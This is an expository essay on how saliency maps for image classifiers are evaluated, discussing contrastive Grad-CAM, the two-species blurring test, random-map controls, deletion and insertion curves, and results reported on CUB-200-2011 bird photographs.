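Even if the parts' contributions to the logit add up exactly, the softmax shrinks changes in probability near 0 and 1. Removing a part worth 1 logit lowers a probability of 0.50 to 0.27, but it lowers 0.98 only to 0.95 and 0.9997 only to 0.9991.

Suppose the fulmar leads the albatross by 10 logits, and ten parts of the bird contribute 1 each to that lead. Removing the first five lowers the fulmar's share of the two species' combined probability by less than 0.01. Removing the other five lowers it from 0.99 to 0.50. The parts are equally important, but a curve plotted from these shares is flat at first and then steep, so it is very little help in judging whether the map ranked the right parts highest. Similarly, a species with a probability near zero can lose more support without any visible fall.

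Hesse and colleagues avoid the compression of the probabilities in their single-part test by measuring the target logit, but this logit carries no information about the other species. Eriksson and colleagues note that the gradients of the probabilities also go to zero when one class dominates. This shrinks all the scores on a map computed from the probability, but it should not change their signs, and the two-species test uses only the signs.

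### The pull towards one half

If you remove the whole bird from the three-species example, all three logits are 0. Each species then has a probability of one third, so the albatross and the fulmar each have half of their combined probability. The leader's share falls from 0.73 to 0.50 and the runner-up's rises from 0.27 to 0.50, regardless of the saliency map.

A real network may give some species a higher probability than others even when the image is empty, so the share for a particular pair will rarely be exactly one half. These differences should roughly cancel over many pairs, but they may not cancel completely, because a species with a higher probability by default is also more likely to be the leader.

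Removing only part of the information should have a smaller effect than removing all of it. If blurring halves the gap between the two logits, a runner-up that started at 0.27 rises to 0.38. The way the test picks its two species probably adds to these changes. The leader is whichever species had the higher probability on the original photograph, sometimes because of a chance detail that many kinds of alteration could destroy. We should therefore expect the leader to fall and the runner-up to rise to some extent, whichever regions the map highlights.

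This may explain two unexpected results from the 2025 re-run. In one, keeping only the negative regions of the runner-up's ordinary Grad-CAM map raised the runner-up's share from 0.288 to 0.402. That rise suggests the map has its signs wrong, but the pull alone could produce a rise of this size if blurring shrank the logit gap by a little more than half. This estimate treats the averages as if they came from a single photograph.

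In the other, keeping only the positive regions of the leader's ordinary Linear Approximation map lowered the leader's share from 0.712 to 0.695. The gap would only have to shrink by about 9% to produce this drop. The map may have picked out regions that do favour the leader, but keeping only those regions may have helped it slightly less than the general loss of information hurt it.

The fall to 0.695 has other possible explanations. An ordinary map explains the logit, so it may carry little information about which of two similar birds scores higher. The fall could also come from altering equal numbers of pixels, which may have cut away some positive regions. Wang and Wang used a different network and set the cut at zero, and the share rose to 0.753 in the same setting. We can't tell from the averages alone which explanation is right.

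This pull can shrink the gap between the two shares but can't reverse it, so a share that crosses one half needs another explanation. The runner-up's share rose to 0.560 when the re-run kept the positive regions of its ordinary Linear Approximation map, and to 0.759 with its contrastive Grad-CAM map. So the choice of regions probably matters in those cases, unless the blur itself favours the runner-up. Even with the ordinary Grad-CAM map, the leader's share fell slightly below one half, to 0.428, when only the negative regions were left.

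### What would a random map score?

The negative regions of the ordinary map raised the runner-up's share from 0.288 to 0.402, but we can't tell whether this supports the map without a random map as a control. The experimenters would generate a map unrelated to the classifier, keep as many pixels as the real map keeps, and run the same test. If random regions raised the share to 0.45, then 0.402 would be lower than chance and would support the map. If they raised it only to 0.35, the same 0.402 would count against the map.

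The random map and the real one must keep the same number of pixels, because a random map can beat a real one just by keeping more of the input. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found this when testing language models on film reviews. Their test kept each word with a probability equal to its importance score and measured how well the remaining words preserved the model's output. Random scores got 0.132 but kept about 80 words on average, while several established methods got about 0.087 and kept only about 20.

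Rescaling the scores so that every method kept the same expected number of words fixed the unfair comparison. Averaged over five datasets, random scores now came last on this test for both language models. On the companion test, which removes the important words, random scores still beat two or three of the eight real methods on each model.

For birds, the shape of the regions probably matters too. Grad-CAM maps highlight smooth blobs, and blurring these can leave a whole head or wing intact, while blurring the same number of scattered pixels would damage every part a little. A fairer random map would have blobs of a similar size, such as those in the map of a different photograph.

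In other image tests, comparing scores with a random control has changed what they seem to mean. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, computed deletion curves for a classifier that sorts breast MRI scans into three classes. Grad-CAM's area under the curve was similar whether they blacked out the regions (0.347) or made the network ignore them by blocking them in its attention computation (0.336). A random ordering scored 0.355 with blacking out and 0.512 with blocking, so Grad-CAM was barely better than chance in the first case and far better in the second.

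With blacking out, all six real methods scored between 0.346 and 0.358, close to the random result. These scores are slightly above one third, which may reflect the same effect in a test with three classes. If the network gives the same three probabilities for every blacked-out scan, the average over the three classes must be one third, because the probabilities add up to 1.

Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*, also report that common masking measures fail to separate some leading methods from random scores. They attribute this to removing pixels cumulatively. The test removes the lowest-ranked pixels only after nearly all the others, so it never directly compares their effect with that of the highest-ranked pixels.

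Their alternative ranks the pixels by score, divides them into groups of equal size, and replaces one group at a time. For every pair of groups, it checks whether the one with the higher scores has the larger effect, giving more weight to pairs with a bigger difference in score. The results had rank correlations of only 0.18 to 0.22 with those of the older measures, which correlated with one another at 0.48 on average. Wu and colleagues say that their measure separates real maps from random ones. But because it replaces one group at a time, it should have trouble with redundancy. If the bill and the tail are in different groups, replacing only one of them may not change the probability.

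*A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) reports similar failures for two other measures. One checks whether deleting the relevant pixels lowers the output, and it could not distinguish randomly chosen pixels from those chosen by real methods. The other crops the image to the smallest rectangle that contains the top-ranked pixels and checks whether the prediction stays the same. Of the networks tested, it clearly distinguished random pixels from real methods' choices only on a vision transformer.

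### Which species, and which photographs?

The expected direction also depends on which species' probability the test measures. Suppose the three-species photograph shows an albatross, but the classifier predicts a fulmar. The bill supports the fulmar prediction, so removing it should lower the fulmar's probability and raise the albatross's. If an experimenter makes the map for the fulmar but measures the albatross's probability, an accurate map will seem backwards.

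Published tests differ on which class to explain. Wu and colleagues explain the class the classifier predicts. Hesse and colleagues explain the class on the label, though they leave misclassified images out of one of their tests. Poolpol and colleagues list this choice among the design decisions that affect results. Their classifier was right on only 57% of its test scans, so the predicted and true classes would differ for the other 43%.

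For a test of faithfulness, the predicted class is usually a better choice than the true class, since the map is supposed to explain what the classifier did. In a misclassified photograph, the true class often starts with a low probability, so the area under its deletion curve is small and almost any map scores well. But an experimenter who wants to know why the classifier failed to recognize an albatross does need to follow the true class, and has to make the map for that class too.

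The experimenter has to measure the same species before and after masking. If they instead picked the more probable of the two species again for each masked photograph, its share of their combined probability could never fall below one half. The two-species test avoids this by fixing both species before masking.

Restricting the test to photographs with a close runner-up makes small changes in the logits easier to see than on photographs that are easy to classify. This is because the shares start away from the ends of the range. A part worth 1 logit moves a share of 0.712 to 0.48, but a share of 0.985 only to 0.96. Eriksson and colleagues suspect that the restriction was also made because a contrastive map tends to turn into an ordinary one when a single species dominates.

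When the logits change a lot, the comparison can reverse. In the re-run, keeping only the negative regions of the leader's ordinary Grad-CAM map lowered its share by 0.28 in the ambiguous photographs and by 0.54 in the confident ones. The shares ended in nearly the same place, at 0.428 and 0.442, so most of the difference comes from where they started. The larger fall is therefore weak evidence that the map works better on confident photographs.

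## Does a test scored in probability favour maps built from probability?

Contrastive Grad-CAM starts from a class probability, and the two-species test measures a ratio of probabilities. Ordinary Grad-CAM starts from a logit, which the test never measures on its own. The contrastive map might therefore score higher because both it and the test use probabilities, not because it describes the classifier better.

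### The algebra of a contrastive map

Let $M^t$ be the ordinary map of species $t$'s logit, without the ReLU. To get the contrastive map, Wang and Wang subtract a weighted average of all the other species' maps:

$$M^t_{\text{contrast}} = M^t - \sum_{s \neq t} \alpha_s M^s, \qquad \alpha_s = \frac{e^{y_s}}{\sum_{k \neq t} e^{y_k}}$$

The weights $\alpha_s$ are a softmax over the other species' logits, so they add up to 1 and the species with the highest logits get most of the weight. In the photograph where the classifier gave fulmar 0.731 and albatross 0.221, the albatross map subtracts the fulmar map with weight 0.94 and the maps of the other 198 species with weights that total 0.06.

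Computing 200 maps for every photograph would be slow, but there is a shortcut. The softmax has simple derivatives:

$$\frac{\partial p_t}{\partial y_t} = p_t(1-p_t), \qquad \frac{\partial p_t}{\partial y_s} = -p_t\,p_s \quad (s \neq t)$$

Grad-CAM without its ReLU is linear in the gradients, meaning that adding two gradients adds the two maps. By the chain rule, a Grad-CAM map that starts from the probability $p_t$ is therefore

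$$M^t_{p} = p_t(1-p_t)\Big(M^t - \sum_{s \neq t} \frac{p_s}{1-p_t}\, M^s\Big)$$

The fraction $p_s/(1-p_t)$ is species $s$'s share of the probability not assigned to species $t$, which is $\alpha_s$. The map computed from the probability is therefore the contrastive map multiplied by a positive number, so every pixel keeps its sign and rank. One backward pass through the network is enough to compute the map.

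The same argument covers plain gradients, Linear Approximation and XGrad-CAM. It fails for any method that applies a ReLU or an absolute value to each map before the subtraction. It would also fail if someone rescaled the maps first, which Eriksson and colleagues suggest for future work. They found on 1,000 random ImageNet photographs that a class's gradient map tends to grow with its logit, so they expect the map of a dominant class to have about three to four times the weight of the others. Rescaling would correct this imbalance, but the result would no longer be a map of the probability.

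Wang and Wang compare their weighting with two older ones. Mean contrast subtracts the plain average of the other species' maps, and max contrast subtracts only the map of the strongest other species. The toy albatross example with 198 other species at logits of 0 shows the difference. The body adds 4 to the logits of both the albatross and the fulmar, the wing adds 1 to the albatross's logit, and the bill adds 2 to the fulmar's.

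| Map of albatross | Body | Wing | Bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Mean contrast | 3.98 | 1 | −0.01 |
| Max contrast | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| Weighted contrast | 1.32 | 1 | −1.34 |

Mean contrast barely changes the ordinary map, because the fulmar gets a weight of only 1/199. Both teams saw this in their pictures of real birds. Max contrast gives the body a score of zero, because the body doesn't distinguish an albatross from a fulmar. The weighted map gives the body a positive score, because the body does distinguish an albatross from the 198 other species, which together have about a quarter of the probability in this example.

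In one of Wang and Wang's photographs, the bird's head supports both the top-ranked species, groove-billed ani, and the third-ranked, shiny cowbird. The weighted map shows that the head supports the cowbird more. Max contrast misses this because it compares the ani only with the runner-up.

### When two species dominate

The share of one leading species depends only on $y_1 - y_2$, so a gradient map of the share would be, up to a positive factor, $M^1 - M^2$ for the leader and $M^2 - M^1$ for the runner-up. These two differences are the max contrast maps. If the two species hold nearly all the probability, each has a weight close to 1 in the other's map, so the weighted maps become nearly the same two differences. The contrastive map is then very close to a map of the quantity that the test measures.

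The two species' maps also become nearly negatives of each other. In the real albatross photograph, the albatross map is $M^a - 0.94M^f$ and the fulmar map is $M^f - 0.82M^a$, apart from small contributions from other species. Both maps can be positive in a place that separates the two seabirds from all other birds, but their signs will usually be opposite wherever one seabird has clearly more support than the other.

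If the maps were exact mirror images, the leader's score for positive regions and the runner-up's score for negative regions would add up to 1. In the 2025 run, the runner-up's score of 0.199 would imply 0.801 for the leader, which measured 0.858. For the other pair, 0.271 would imply 0.729, and the measured value is 0.759. The gaps in 2022 were only about 0.02, perhaps because only the re-run equalized the number of altered pixels. In both runs, one score in each pair largely predicts the other, so the contrastive map's four successes are closer to two independent ones.

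If a method drew the same map for both species, each cut would leave the same photograph for both, and their shares would add up to exactly 1 however the blur affected the classifier. With the positive regions kept, the shares for ordinary Grad-CAM add up to 1.16 in 2022 and 1.21 in 2025, while those for contrastive Grad-CAM add up to 1.62 in both runs. So the ordinary maps of the two species seem to differ in a useful way, but much less than the contrastive ones. Some of ordinary Grad-CAM's excess over 1 could also arise if the leader's map kept more of the photograph than the runner-up's.

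### Small changes to every pixel

Wang and Wang also ran an experiment without masks, on the 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet and nine common convolutional networks. For each photograph they computed four gradient maps of the target class: ordinary, mean contrast, max contrast and weighted contrast. They then raised each pixel value slightly where the map was positive and lowered it slightly where the map was negative:

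$$x^{(n+1)} = x^{(n)} + \frac{\epsilon}{N}\,\mathrm{sign}\big(M^t(x^{(n)})\big)$$

Here $N$ is the number of steps (1, 2 or 10) and $\epsilon$ is the largest total change to any pixel value. The limit was 0.003, not the published 0.001. Each step is $\epsilon/N$, so it is 0.003 with one step and 0.0003 with ten. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and an ordinary image file stores 256 levels of brightness per colour, so a change of 0.003 is smaller than one level. The paper's formula for this limit swaps the minimum and maximum, so following it literally would let a pixel take any value from 0 to 1.

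Wang and Wang found that the weighted map raised the target's probability and the network's accuracy more than the other three maps did. Probability and accuracy changed together, but the logit did not change with them. Eriksson and colleagues found the same pattern with the corrected limit. Image changes based on the weighted and max-contrast maps raised probability and accuracy, while those based on the ordinary and mean-contrast maps raised the logit. Some of their numbers differed from Wang and Wang's, which they attributed to newer network weights.

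Most of this follows from calculus. For a very small change to the image, the output of any smooth function moves by approximately the sum of each pixel's gradient times its change. If no pixel may change by more than $\epsilon$, this sum is largest when every pixel moves by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its gradient's sign. So following the signs of the logit's gradient raises the logit fastest, and the same is true of the probability and its own gradient. The ten-step procedure applies the same rule, recomputing the gradient as it goes.

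The experiment shows that the difference between the two gradients matters in practice. If they had pointed in nearly the same direction, a logit map would have explained the probability just as well. But the experiment can't show that the weighted map is more faithful, because each kind of map did best on the quantity it came from.

### Was the result bound to come out this way?

Eriksson and colleagues object that all of the paper's results use class probability to judge the maps. They think it obvious that a map computed from the probability will beat the same kind of map computed from the logit, and they call the results "very expected", especially the ImageNet experiment and the table for the two-species test. They think the pictures of what separates two classes may be the paper's greatest contribution. They also point out that computing maps from the probability was already common,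 and that the Grad-CAM paper mentions it.

Wang and Wang's paper can be used to defend scoring in probability. An explanation of why the classifier chose a fulmar and not an albatross has to compare the two species, and the logit of one species contains no comparison. For that question, probability is the right measure, and a map of a single logit scores worse because it explains one species' logit rather than the choice between the two.

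Wang and Wang support this with a two-class classifier. An engineer can build it with one output $y$, which a sigmoid turns into the probability of the first class, or with two outputs $y_1$ and $y_2$ and a softmax. In a linear model, the one-output version gives feature $x_i$ the score $w_i x_i$. In the two-output version, the probability depends on $y_1 - y_2$, so the corresponding score is $(w^1_i - w^2_i)x_i$. Wang and Wang prove that training by gradient descent makes $w^1 - w^2$ equivalent to $w$. A map of $y_1$ alone uses only $w^1$, so it can differ from the one-output map even when both classifiers make the same predictions.

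That is a good argument for the contrastive map when the question is contrastive, but it doesn't make probability the right measure for every map. Wang and Wang accept this in their conclusion, saying that logit maps are better at locating the object, probability maps are better at showing the contrast, and the choice depends on what the user wants to know.

The objection is strongest for the ImageNet experiment, where the outcome follows almost directly from the definition of a gradient. It is weaker for the two-species bird test, which blurs large parts of the photograph. A gradient describes the effect of tiny pixel changes, and the network could have responded quite differently to such large ones. Grad-CAM also averages the gradients and works on a 14 × 14 grid, which could introduce errors into the finished map. Contrastive Grad-CAM and contrastive Linear Approximation start from the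 same probability, yet their scores for the leader's positive regions differed by 0.07 in the re-run, so the starting point alone doesn't determine the score.

The bird result is therefore decent evidence that the contrastive map marks regions that shift the balance between two species. But it is poor evidence that ordinary Grad-CAM misdescribes the classifier, because the ordinary map describes the target's logit and the test doesn't measure that. A matching test would keep the positive regions of both maps and measure the target's logit, and we should expect the ordinary map to do better on it. Neither team's table of bird results includes this test.

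Comparing several contrastive maps with one another would also help, since they would all target the same quantity. Max contrast is the obvious candidate because it follows the two-species share even more closely than the weighted map does. Both teams compared it with the weighted map on birds, but only by eye, and left it out of the tables of shares. Other researchers' contrastive methods are missing too. According to Eriksson and colleagues, Wang and Wang defended this omission during peer review by saying that many of those methods look for ways to change an image into another class. Eriksson and colleagues accept the defence, partly because many of the methods suit only simple images such as handwritten digits.

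### Subtracting one similar species

*Finer-CAM* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler contrast. For target species $c$ and a similar species $d$, it applies Grad-CAM to $y_c - \gamma y_d$ instead of $y_c$, where $\gamma$ sets how much of $y_d$ to subtract. This is ordinary Grad-CAM when $\gamma = 0$, and max contrast followed by a ReLU when $\gamma = 1$ and $d$ is the strongest rival. By default, $\gamma$ is 0.6 and the result is averaged over three similar species.

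With $\gamma = 0.6$, part of the shared evidence stays in the map. In the toy albatross example, with the fulmar as the only comparison, the body gets 4 − 0.6 × 4 = 1.6 and the wing gets 1. The body is still the brightest part, although only the wing favours the albatross over the fulmar. Setting $\gamma = 1$ would reduce the body's value to 0.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on CUB-200-2011 and on Birds-525, a collection of 525 species. Their classifiers used a pretrained image encoder, CLIP, with a linear layer on top. They blanked out the 5% or 10% of pixels with the highest scores and measured what they call the relative drop:

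$$RD = (p_c - p_c^{*}) - (p_d - p_d^{*})$$

The stars mark the probabilities after masking, and $d$ is the most similar species. A drop for the target counts for the map and a drop for the similar species counts against it, so a map does badly if it marks features that the classifier uses to recognise both. Like the two-species test, this measure involves a pair of species. But it uses their class probabilities over all species, so it also registers a drop in both that would not show in their relative probability.

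| Masked pixels and collection | Grad-CAM | Finer-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| Relative drop, 5%, Birds-525 | 0.174 | 0.192 |
| Relative drop, 10%, Birds-525 | 0.245 | 0.260 |
| Relative drop, 5%, CUB | 0.101 | 0.112 |
| Relative drop, 10%, CUB | 0.113 | 0.121 |
| Area under deletion curve, Birds-525 (lower is better) | 0.079 | 0.076 |
| Area under deletion curve, CUB (lower is better) | 0.024 | 0.024 |

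Finer-CAM clearly improves the relative drop in every row but barely changes the older deletion curve. Zhang and colleagues argue that the whole deletion curve makes little sense for a map of fine details and ignores what happens to the similar species. Both points are reasonable, but Zhang and colleagues proposed the relative drop to suit their own method.

Zhang and colleagues also report results for maps that use only one comparison species. On Birds-525 with 5% of the pixels masked, comparing the target with the classifier's second choice gave a relative drop of 0.198. Comparing it with the third choice gave 0.178, and with the fourth 0.174, the same as Grad-CAM with no comparison. They state that using the second choice directly optimizes their measure.

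These figures come closest to measuring the circularity. Nearly all of the gain disappears when the map contrasts the target with a species other than the likeliest rival. The reply also predicts this, since there is no reason to expect a map that explains "why not the third species?" to do well on a test about the second. An experimenter could separate the two readings by measuring the drop relative to the third species and checking whether the map that uses the third species now scores best. If it did, the maps would be explaining the specific contrast they were built from.

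Zhang and colleagues also measured how much of each map fell inside the box around the bird. On CUB, the score rose from 0.582 to 0.629. This score is independent of the class probabilities, but it measures plausibility, which is how well the map matches what a person would expect it to highlight.

User studies have a similar limit. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), a different team from Wang and Wang, evaluated another contrastive method in *Counterfactual-based Saliency Map*. They used a sanity check, insertion and deletion tests, and a user study in which people's confidence was significantly higher than with standard saliency maps. That confidence is useful if the map is right, but people can also be confident in a wrong map.

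### Training a map on the test score

A contrastive map uses class probability, which the test also measures, but it isn't tuned to improve its test score. Two methods from 2026 do tune their maps to improve the areas under the insertion and deletion curves.

Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, train a second network, the explainer, to draw maps for a classifier that they leave unchanged. During training, they divide each map into a grid of regions, rank the regions, and mask the photograph in that order. The explainer learns to make the deletion area small and the insertion area large. Ordinary sorting would block this training because a tiny change in a score either leaves the order the same or makes it jump. They therefore use soft sorting, in which a region can be partly masked and the result changes smoothly with the scores.

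The method, called AHA, can also train for a few extra steps on the photograph it is explaining, again using the two areas as the goal. The next table gives results for a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a grid of patches), averaged over all 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs and three kinds of replacement.

| Method | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) |
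|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.286 | 0.498 |
| TIS | 0.142 | 0.638 |
| MDA | 0.156 | 0.611 |
| AHA | 0.138 | 0.611 |
| AHA with three extra steps | 0.121 | 0.649 |

TIS makes its maps by running the transformer on many subsets of patches, with no training on the curves. MDA searches for the best order of patches separately for each photograph, using the evaluation measures as its goal. TIS still beat MDA on both areas, and on insertion it also beat AHA without the extra steps, so optimising for the score didn't guarantee the best score.

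The ranking also depends on how the experimenters set up the curves. Schinagl and colleagues repeated the comparison with MDA's own procedure, which uses different replacements and 5,000 photographs that the classifier is confident about. Subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area gave MDA 0.624 and TIS 0.565, the reverse of their order in the main comparison. So a method can do well on the version of the test it was designed around and fall behind on another.

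*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* presents a similar method, Ra-NEM, in which a small network uses the classifier's internal activations to rank the pixels. Each training step keeps a random number of the top-ranked pixels and replaces the others with black, blur or noise. The small network is trained so that the classifier still gives the originally predicted class a high probability. It was trained on 10,000 ImageNet photographs and evaluated on 1,000 others.

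Ra-NEM had the highest insertion area minus deletion area on three of four classifiers, with 0.607 on ResNet50, 0.468 on ConvNeXt and 0.506 on a vision transformer. It came fifth on VGG-16, the type of network in the two-species test, with 0.395. RISE, which averages the results of many random masks, came first there with 0.532. The paper suggests that Ra-NEM sometimes highlights the wrong area because it predicts a map in one go, whereas most of the other methods use the classifier's output for the photograph.

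### Do the other checks settle the worry?

These methods raise a more serious worry than contrastive maps, which at least have a meaning apart from the test. A trained explainer might find masks that disrupt the network's prediction without showing what the network used to make it. Schinagl and colleagues warn that training on single pixels could exploit fine-grained artefacts and weaknesses of the particular network. To reduce this risk, they mask whole regions, vary the size and position of the grid, and penalize isolated high scores.

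They also tried other measures on MDA's 5,000 photographs, again without the extra steps. On ROAD, a masking test that fills in the masked pixels in a way designed to stop the mask's shape from giving information away, AHA scored 0.555 and TIS 0.543. AHA's lead on the insertion and deletion areas for the same photographs had been larger, at 0.716 to 0.565. The scales may not be strictly comparable, but most of that lead seems to come from using the kind of measure AHA was trained on. On a measure that takes the size of the scores into account, MDA came first with 0.497 and AHA second with 0.471. AHA also came close to MDA in outlining objects, though this again tests plausibility.

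The checks on Ra-NEM are also mixed. Its maps changed less on average than those of the other methods when the experimenters added noise to the photograph, which is useful but doesn't show that the maps are correct. Changing the predicted class on ResNet50 also required removing fewer pixels with Ra-NEM (17% of the image) than with RISE (24%). This is another masking test, and it replaces the removed pixels with zeros, one of the replacements that Ra-NEM trained on.

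After the experimenters randomized the classifier's weights, Ra-NEM's new maps had an average rank correlation of only 0.05 with the old ones, so it passed the usual sanity check. But Ra-NEM takes the classifier's activations as input, and random weights scramble them. Its maps would probably change even if it had only learned to outline the main object from normal activations. The paper describes the result as unsurprising, since Ra-NEM never receives the photograph directly.

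An older approach trains the classifier instead of the map. In *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers*, Yoshikawa and Iwata (2024) fine-tune the network so that methods such as Grad-CAM get better insertion and deletion scores on it, with a second term in the training objective to preserve its accuracy. They report better scores on all their datasets. This could be a sensible way to build a classifier that is easier to explain, but it doesn't make maps of the original classifier any more faithful.

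A stronger check is to train a classifier to use a known feature, then see whether the map highlights it. Schinagl and colleagues fine-tuned a vision transformer after adding a small white circle to every training photograph of sunglasses. The classifier's accuracy on sunglasses with the circle rose to 100%, which suggests that it had learned to use the circle. They then applied an AHA explainer that had been trained on the original classifier, without the circle. Its first map highlighted ordinary features of the class. Over up to five extra steps using the fine-tuned classifier's probabilities, the highlighting moved towards the circle.

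In this example, using the deletion and insertion areas as a guide led to a feature that the experimenters had good reason to think mattered. But this is one planted shortcut, which they show in pictures without a score, so we can't tell from it how often the method would find subtler features, such as the differences between two seabirds. The example also shows a risk of the fast version, which skips the extra steps. Its map looked reasonable for sunglasses but missed the circle.

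## What do masking curves show on real bird photographs?

The two-species test splits each map once, at a score of zero. A masking curve tracks the class probability as the experimenter removes regions in order of their scores, so it tests how the map ranks them. Many researchers have plotted such curves for CUB-200-2011, but their results are hard to compare. Published areas under the deletion curve for Grad-CAM on these birds range from 0.02 to 0.49, and this variation probably comes more from the classifiers and procedures than from the maps.

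### One curve by hand

Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a probability of 0.80 for northern fulmar. A saliency map ranks four equal regions of the photograph in the order head, body, wing, sky. The experimenter paints the regions grey one at a time, starting with the head, and runs the classifier after each step. The experimenter then repeats the process on a fresh copy, starting with the sky.

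| Regions removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked first | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Lowest-ranked first | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.01 |

If $c_k$ is the probability after $k$ of the $n$ regions have gone, the area under the curve is

$$A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{c_{k-1}+c_k}{2}$$

The top row gives a deletion area of (0.60 + 0.25 + 0.06 + 0.015)/4 = 0.23. Some papers call this procedure positive perturbation. A low value is good, because removing the regions that matter should make the probability drop sharply early on. The bottom row gives 0.58 for the procedure called negative perturbation. Here a high value is good, because removing the lowest-ranked regions should have little effect on the probability.

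The insertion curve starts from the fully altered photograph and restores the highest-ranked region first. In this example it goes 0.01, 0.45, 0.70, 0.78, 0.80, which is the bottom row read backwards, so its area is also 0.58. Insertion and negative perturbation are therefore the same measurement if both use the same replacement, but many experimenters use black or grey for removal and start the insertion curve from a blurred photograph.

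When deletion and insertion use the same replacement, a random ranking also has equal deletion and insertion areas on average. Halfway through either procedure, for instance, the classifier receives a random half of the photograph. The gap between the two areas, 0.35 in this example, therefore roughly measures how much better the map does than chance.

Papers also differ in how they scale the curve. *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods* (Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère, 2022) divides every probability by the highest one on the curve. Dividing by 0.80 would change the deletion area from 0.23 to 0.29.

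### Scores from a single mask

Average drop and increase in confidence, which came in with the method Grad-CAM++, need only one altered copy of each photograph. The experimenter scales the map to run from 0 to 1 and multiplies each pixel by its score, which darkens the regions that the map considers unimportant. If $p_i$ is the class probability for photograph $i$ and $q_i$ is the probability for the darkened copy, then over $N$ photographs

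$$\text{average drop} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\max(0,\;p_i-q_i)}{p_i}, \qquad \text{increase in confidence} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[q_i>p_i]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. If the class probability falls from 0.80 to 0.60 for one photograph and rises from 0.50 to 0.55 for another, the drops are 25% and 0%, so the average drop is 12.5%. The increase in confidence is 50% because the probability rose for one of the two photographs. A low average drop and a high increase in confidence count as good.

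Average drop has a loophole, because a map that scores every pixel 1 leaves the photograph unchanged and gets a perfect score of 0. Its increase in confidence would also be 0, which is the worst score on that metric. Gomez and colleagues mention a variant that masks the high-scoring regions instead, so that a large drop is good. The same map would do well on this variant too, because it would black out the whole photograph.

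The single-mask scores can disagree with the curves. In *One Size Doesn't Fit All* (2026), Grad-CAM++ beat Grad-CAM on insertion, deletion and increase in confidence on one network, but its average drop was worse, at 46% against 33%. On another network, it did better on average drop but worse on deletion. Only the 13-point gap in average drop is large compared with the published standard errors, so most of these comparisons are close to ties.

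### Two maps with the same ranking

Two saliency maps that rank the regions of a photograph in the same order have identical deletion and insertion curves, even if the maps look different. For example, one map might score the head, body, wing and sky 0.80, 0.60, 0.16 and 0.02, while another scores them 1.00, 0.10, 0.09 and 0.08. The head and body look bright in the first map, but only the head does in the second.

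Gomez and colleagues took a Score-CAM map for a real bird photograph and rescaled its scores in several ways that keep their order. The resulting pictures range from a broad glow to a small spot, but all of them get the same areas under the two masking curves. If a user reads brightness as the amount of importance, the curves have not tested that reading.

As a supplement, they propose deletion correlation, the linear correlation between each region's score and the fall in probability when that region is removed. In the worked example, the falls are 0.40, 0.30, 0.08 and 0.01. The first map's scores are exactly twice these falls, so its deletion correlation is 1. The second map's is 0.75. Insertion correlation is the linear correlation between the scores and the rises in probability as regions are restored to a blurred photograph.

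These correlations still depend on the order of removal, since the body's fall of 0.30 happened after the head had already gone.

The third proposal is sparsity, the highest score divided by the mean score after rescaling the map to run from 0 to 1. It is 2.1 for the first map and 3.9 for the second. The calculation doesn't use the classifier, so sparsity measures how concentrated a map is but not whether it is concentrated in the right place.

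### Five methods on one bird classifier

Gomez and colleagues computed these scores on CUB-200-2011 for a ResNet50, a standard convolutional network. They blacked out the photograph one map cell at a time for the deletion curve and started from a blurred photograph for the insertion curve. Both curves track the probability of the species the classifier first predicted.

| Method | Deletion area | Insertion area | Deletion correlation | Insertion correlation |
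|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.0286 | 0.16 | 0.35 | −0.12 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.0161 | 0.21 | 0.35 | −0.07 |
| Score-CAM | 0.0207 | 0.27 | 0.32 | −0.05 |
| Ablation-CAM | 0.0215 | 0.26 | 0.36 | −0.04 |
| RISE | 0.0279 | 0.18 | 0.57 | −0.11 |

Grad-CAM++ has the best deletion area, Score-CAM the best insertion area, RISE the best deletion correlation and Ablation-CAM the best insertion correlation. Grad-CAM comes last on both areas. Because a different method wins on each measure, the table doesn't show that any one method is the most faithful. It also lacks margins of error and scores for a random ranking.

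Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM may have an advantage on the insertion curve because they use masking to build their maps. Score-CAM weights each feature map by the classifier's confidence in an image masked with that map, and Ablation-CAM weights each one by how much the target score changes when it is removed (reviewed in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, 2026). This is circular, though less so than training a method on the curves themselves.

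The results also include a row labelled "AM", probably the network's plain activation map, which would be the same for every species. It has the worst deletion area, 0.0362, but its insertion area of 0.22 is better than those of Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and RISE. If AM is the activation map, a map can do fairly well on insertion by showing where the bird is, without distinguishing between species.

The insertion correlations are all slightly negative. Gomez and colleagues conclude that the scores reflect each region's effect about as well as random values would, though they add that nobody had designed these methods to do that. This may be partly because the softmax shrinks changes near zero, where the curve starts. A less important region that returns later, when the species is close to overtaking its rivals, can then raise the probability more than an important region that returned early, which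 would give an accurate map a poor insertion correlation.

### Grad-CAM on the same birds in other papers

The areas under the curves vary a lot with the classifier and the set-up. *Less is More* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) and *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (Shu, 2026) also report scores for Grad-CAM on CUB-200-2011.

| Source | Network | Deletion area | Insertion area |
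|---|---|---|---|
| Gomez and colleagues | ResNet50 | 0.029 | 0.16 |
| Chen and colleagues | ResNet-101 | 0.081 | 0.722 |
| Shu | ConvNeXt-Base | 0.489 | 0.563 |

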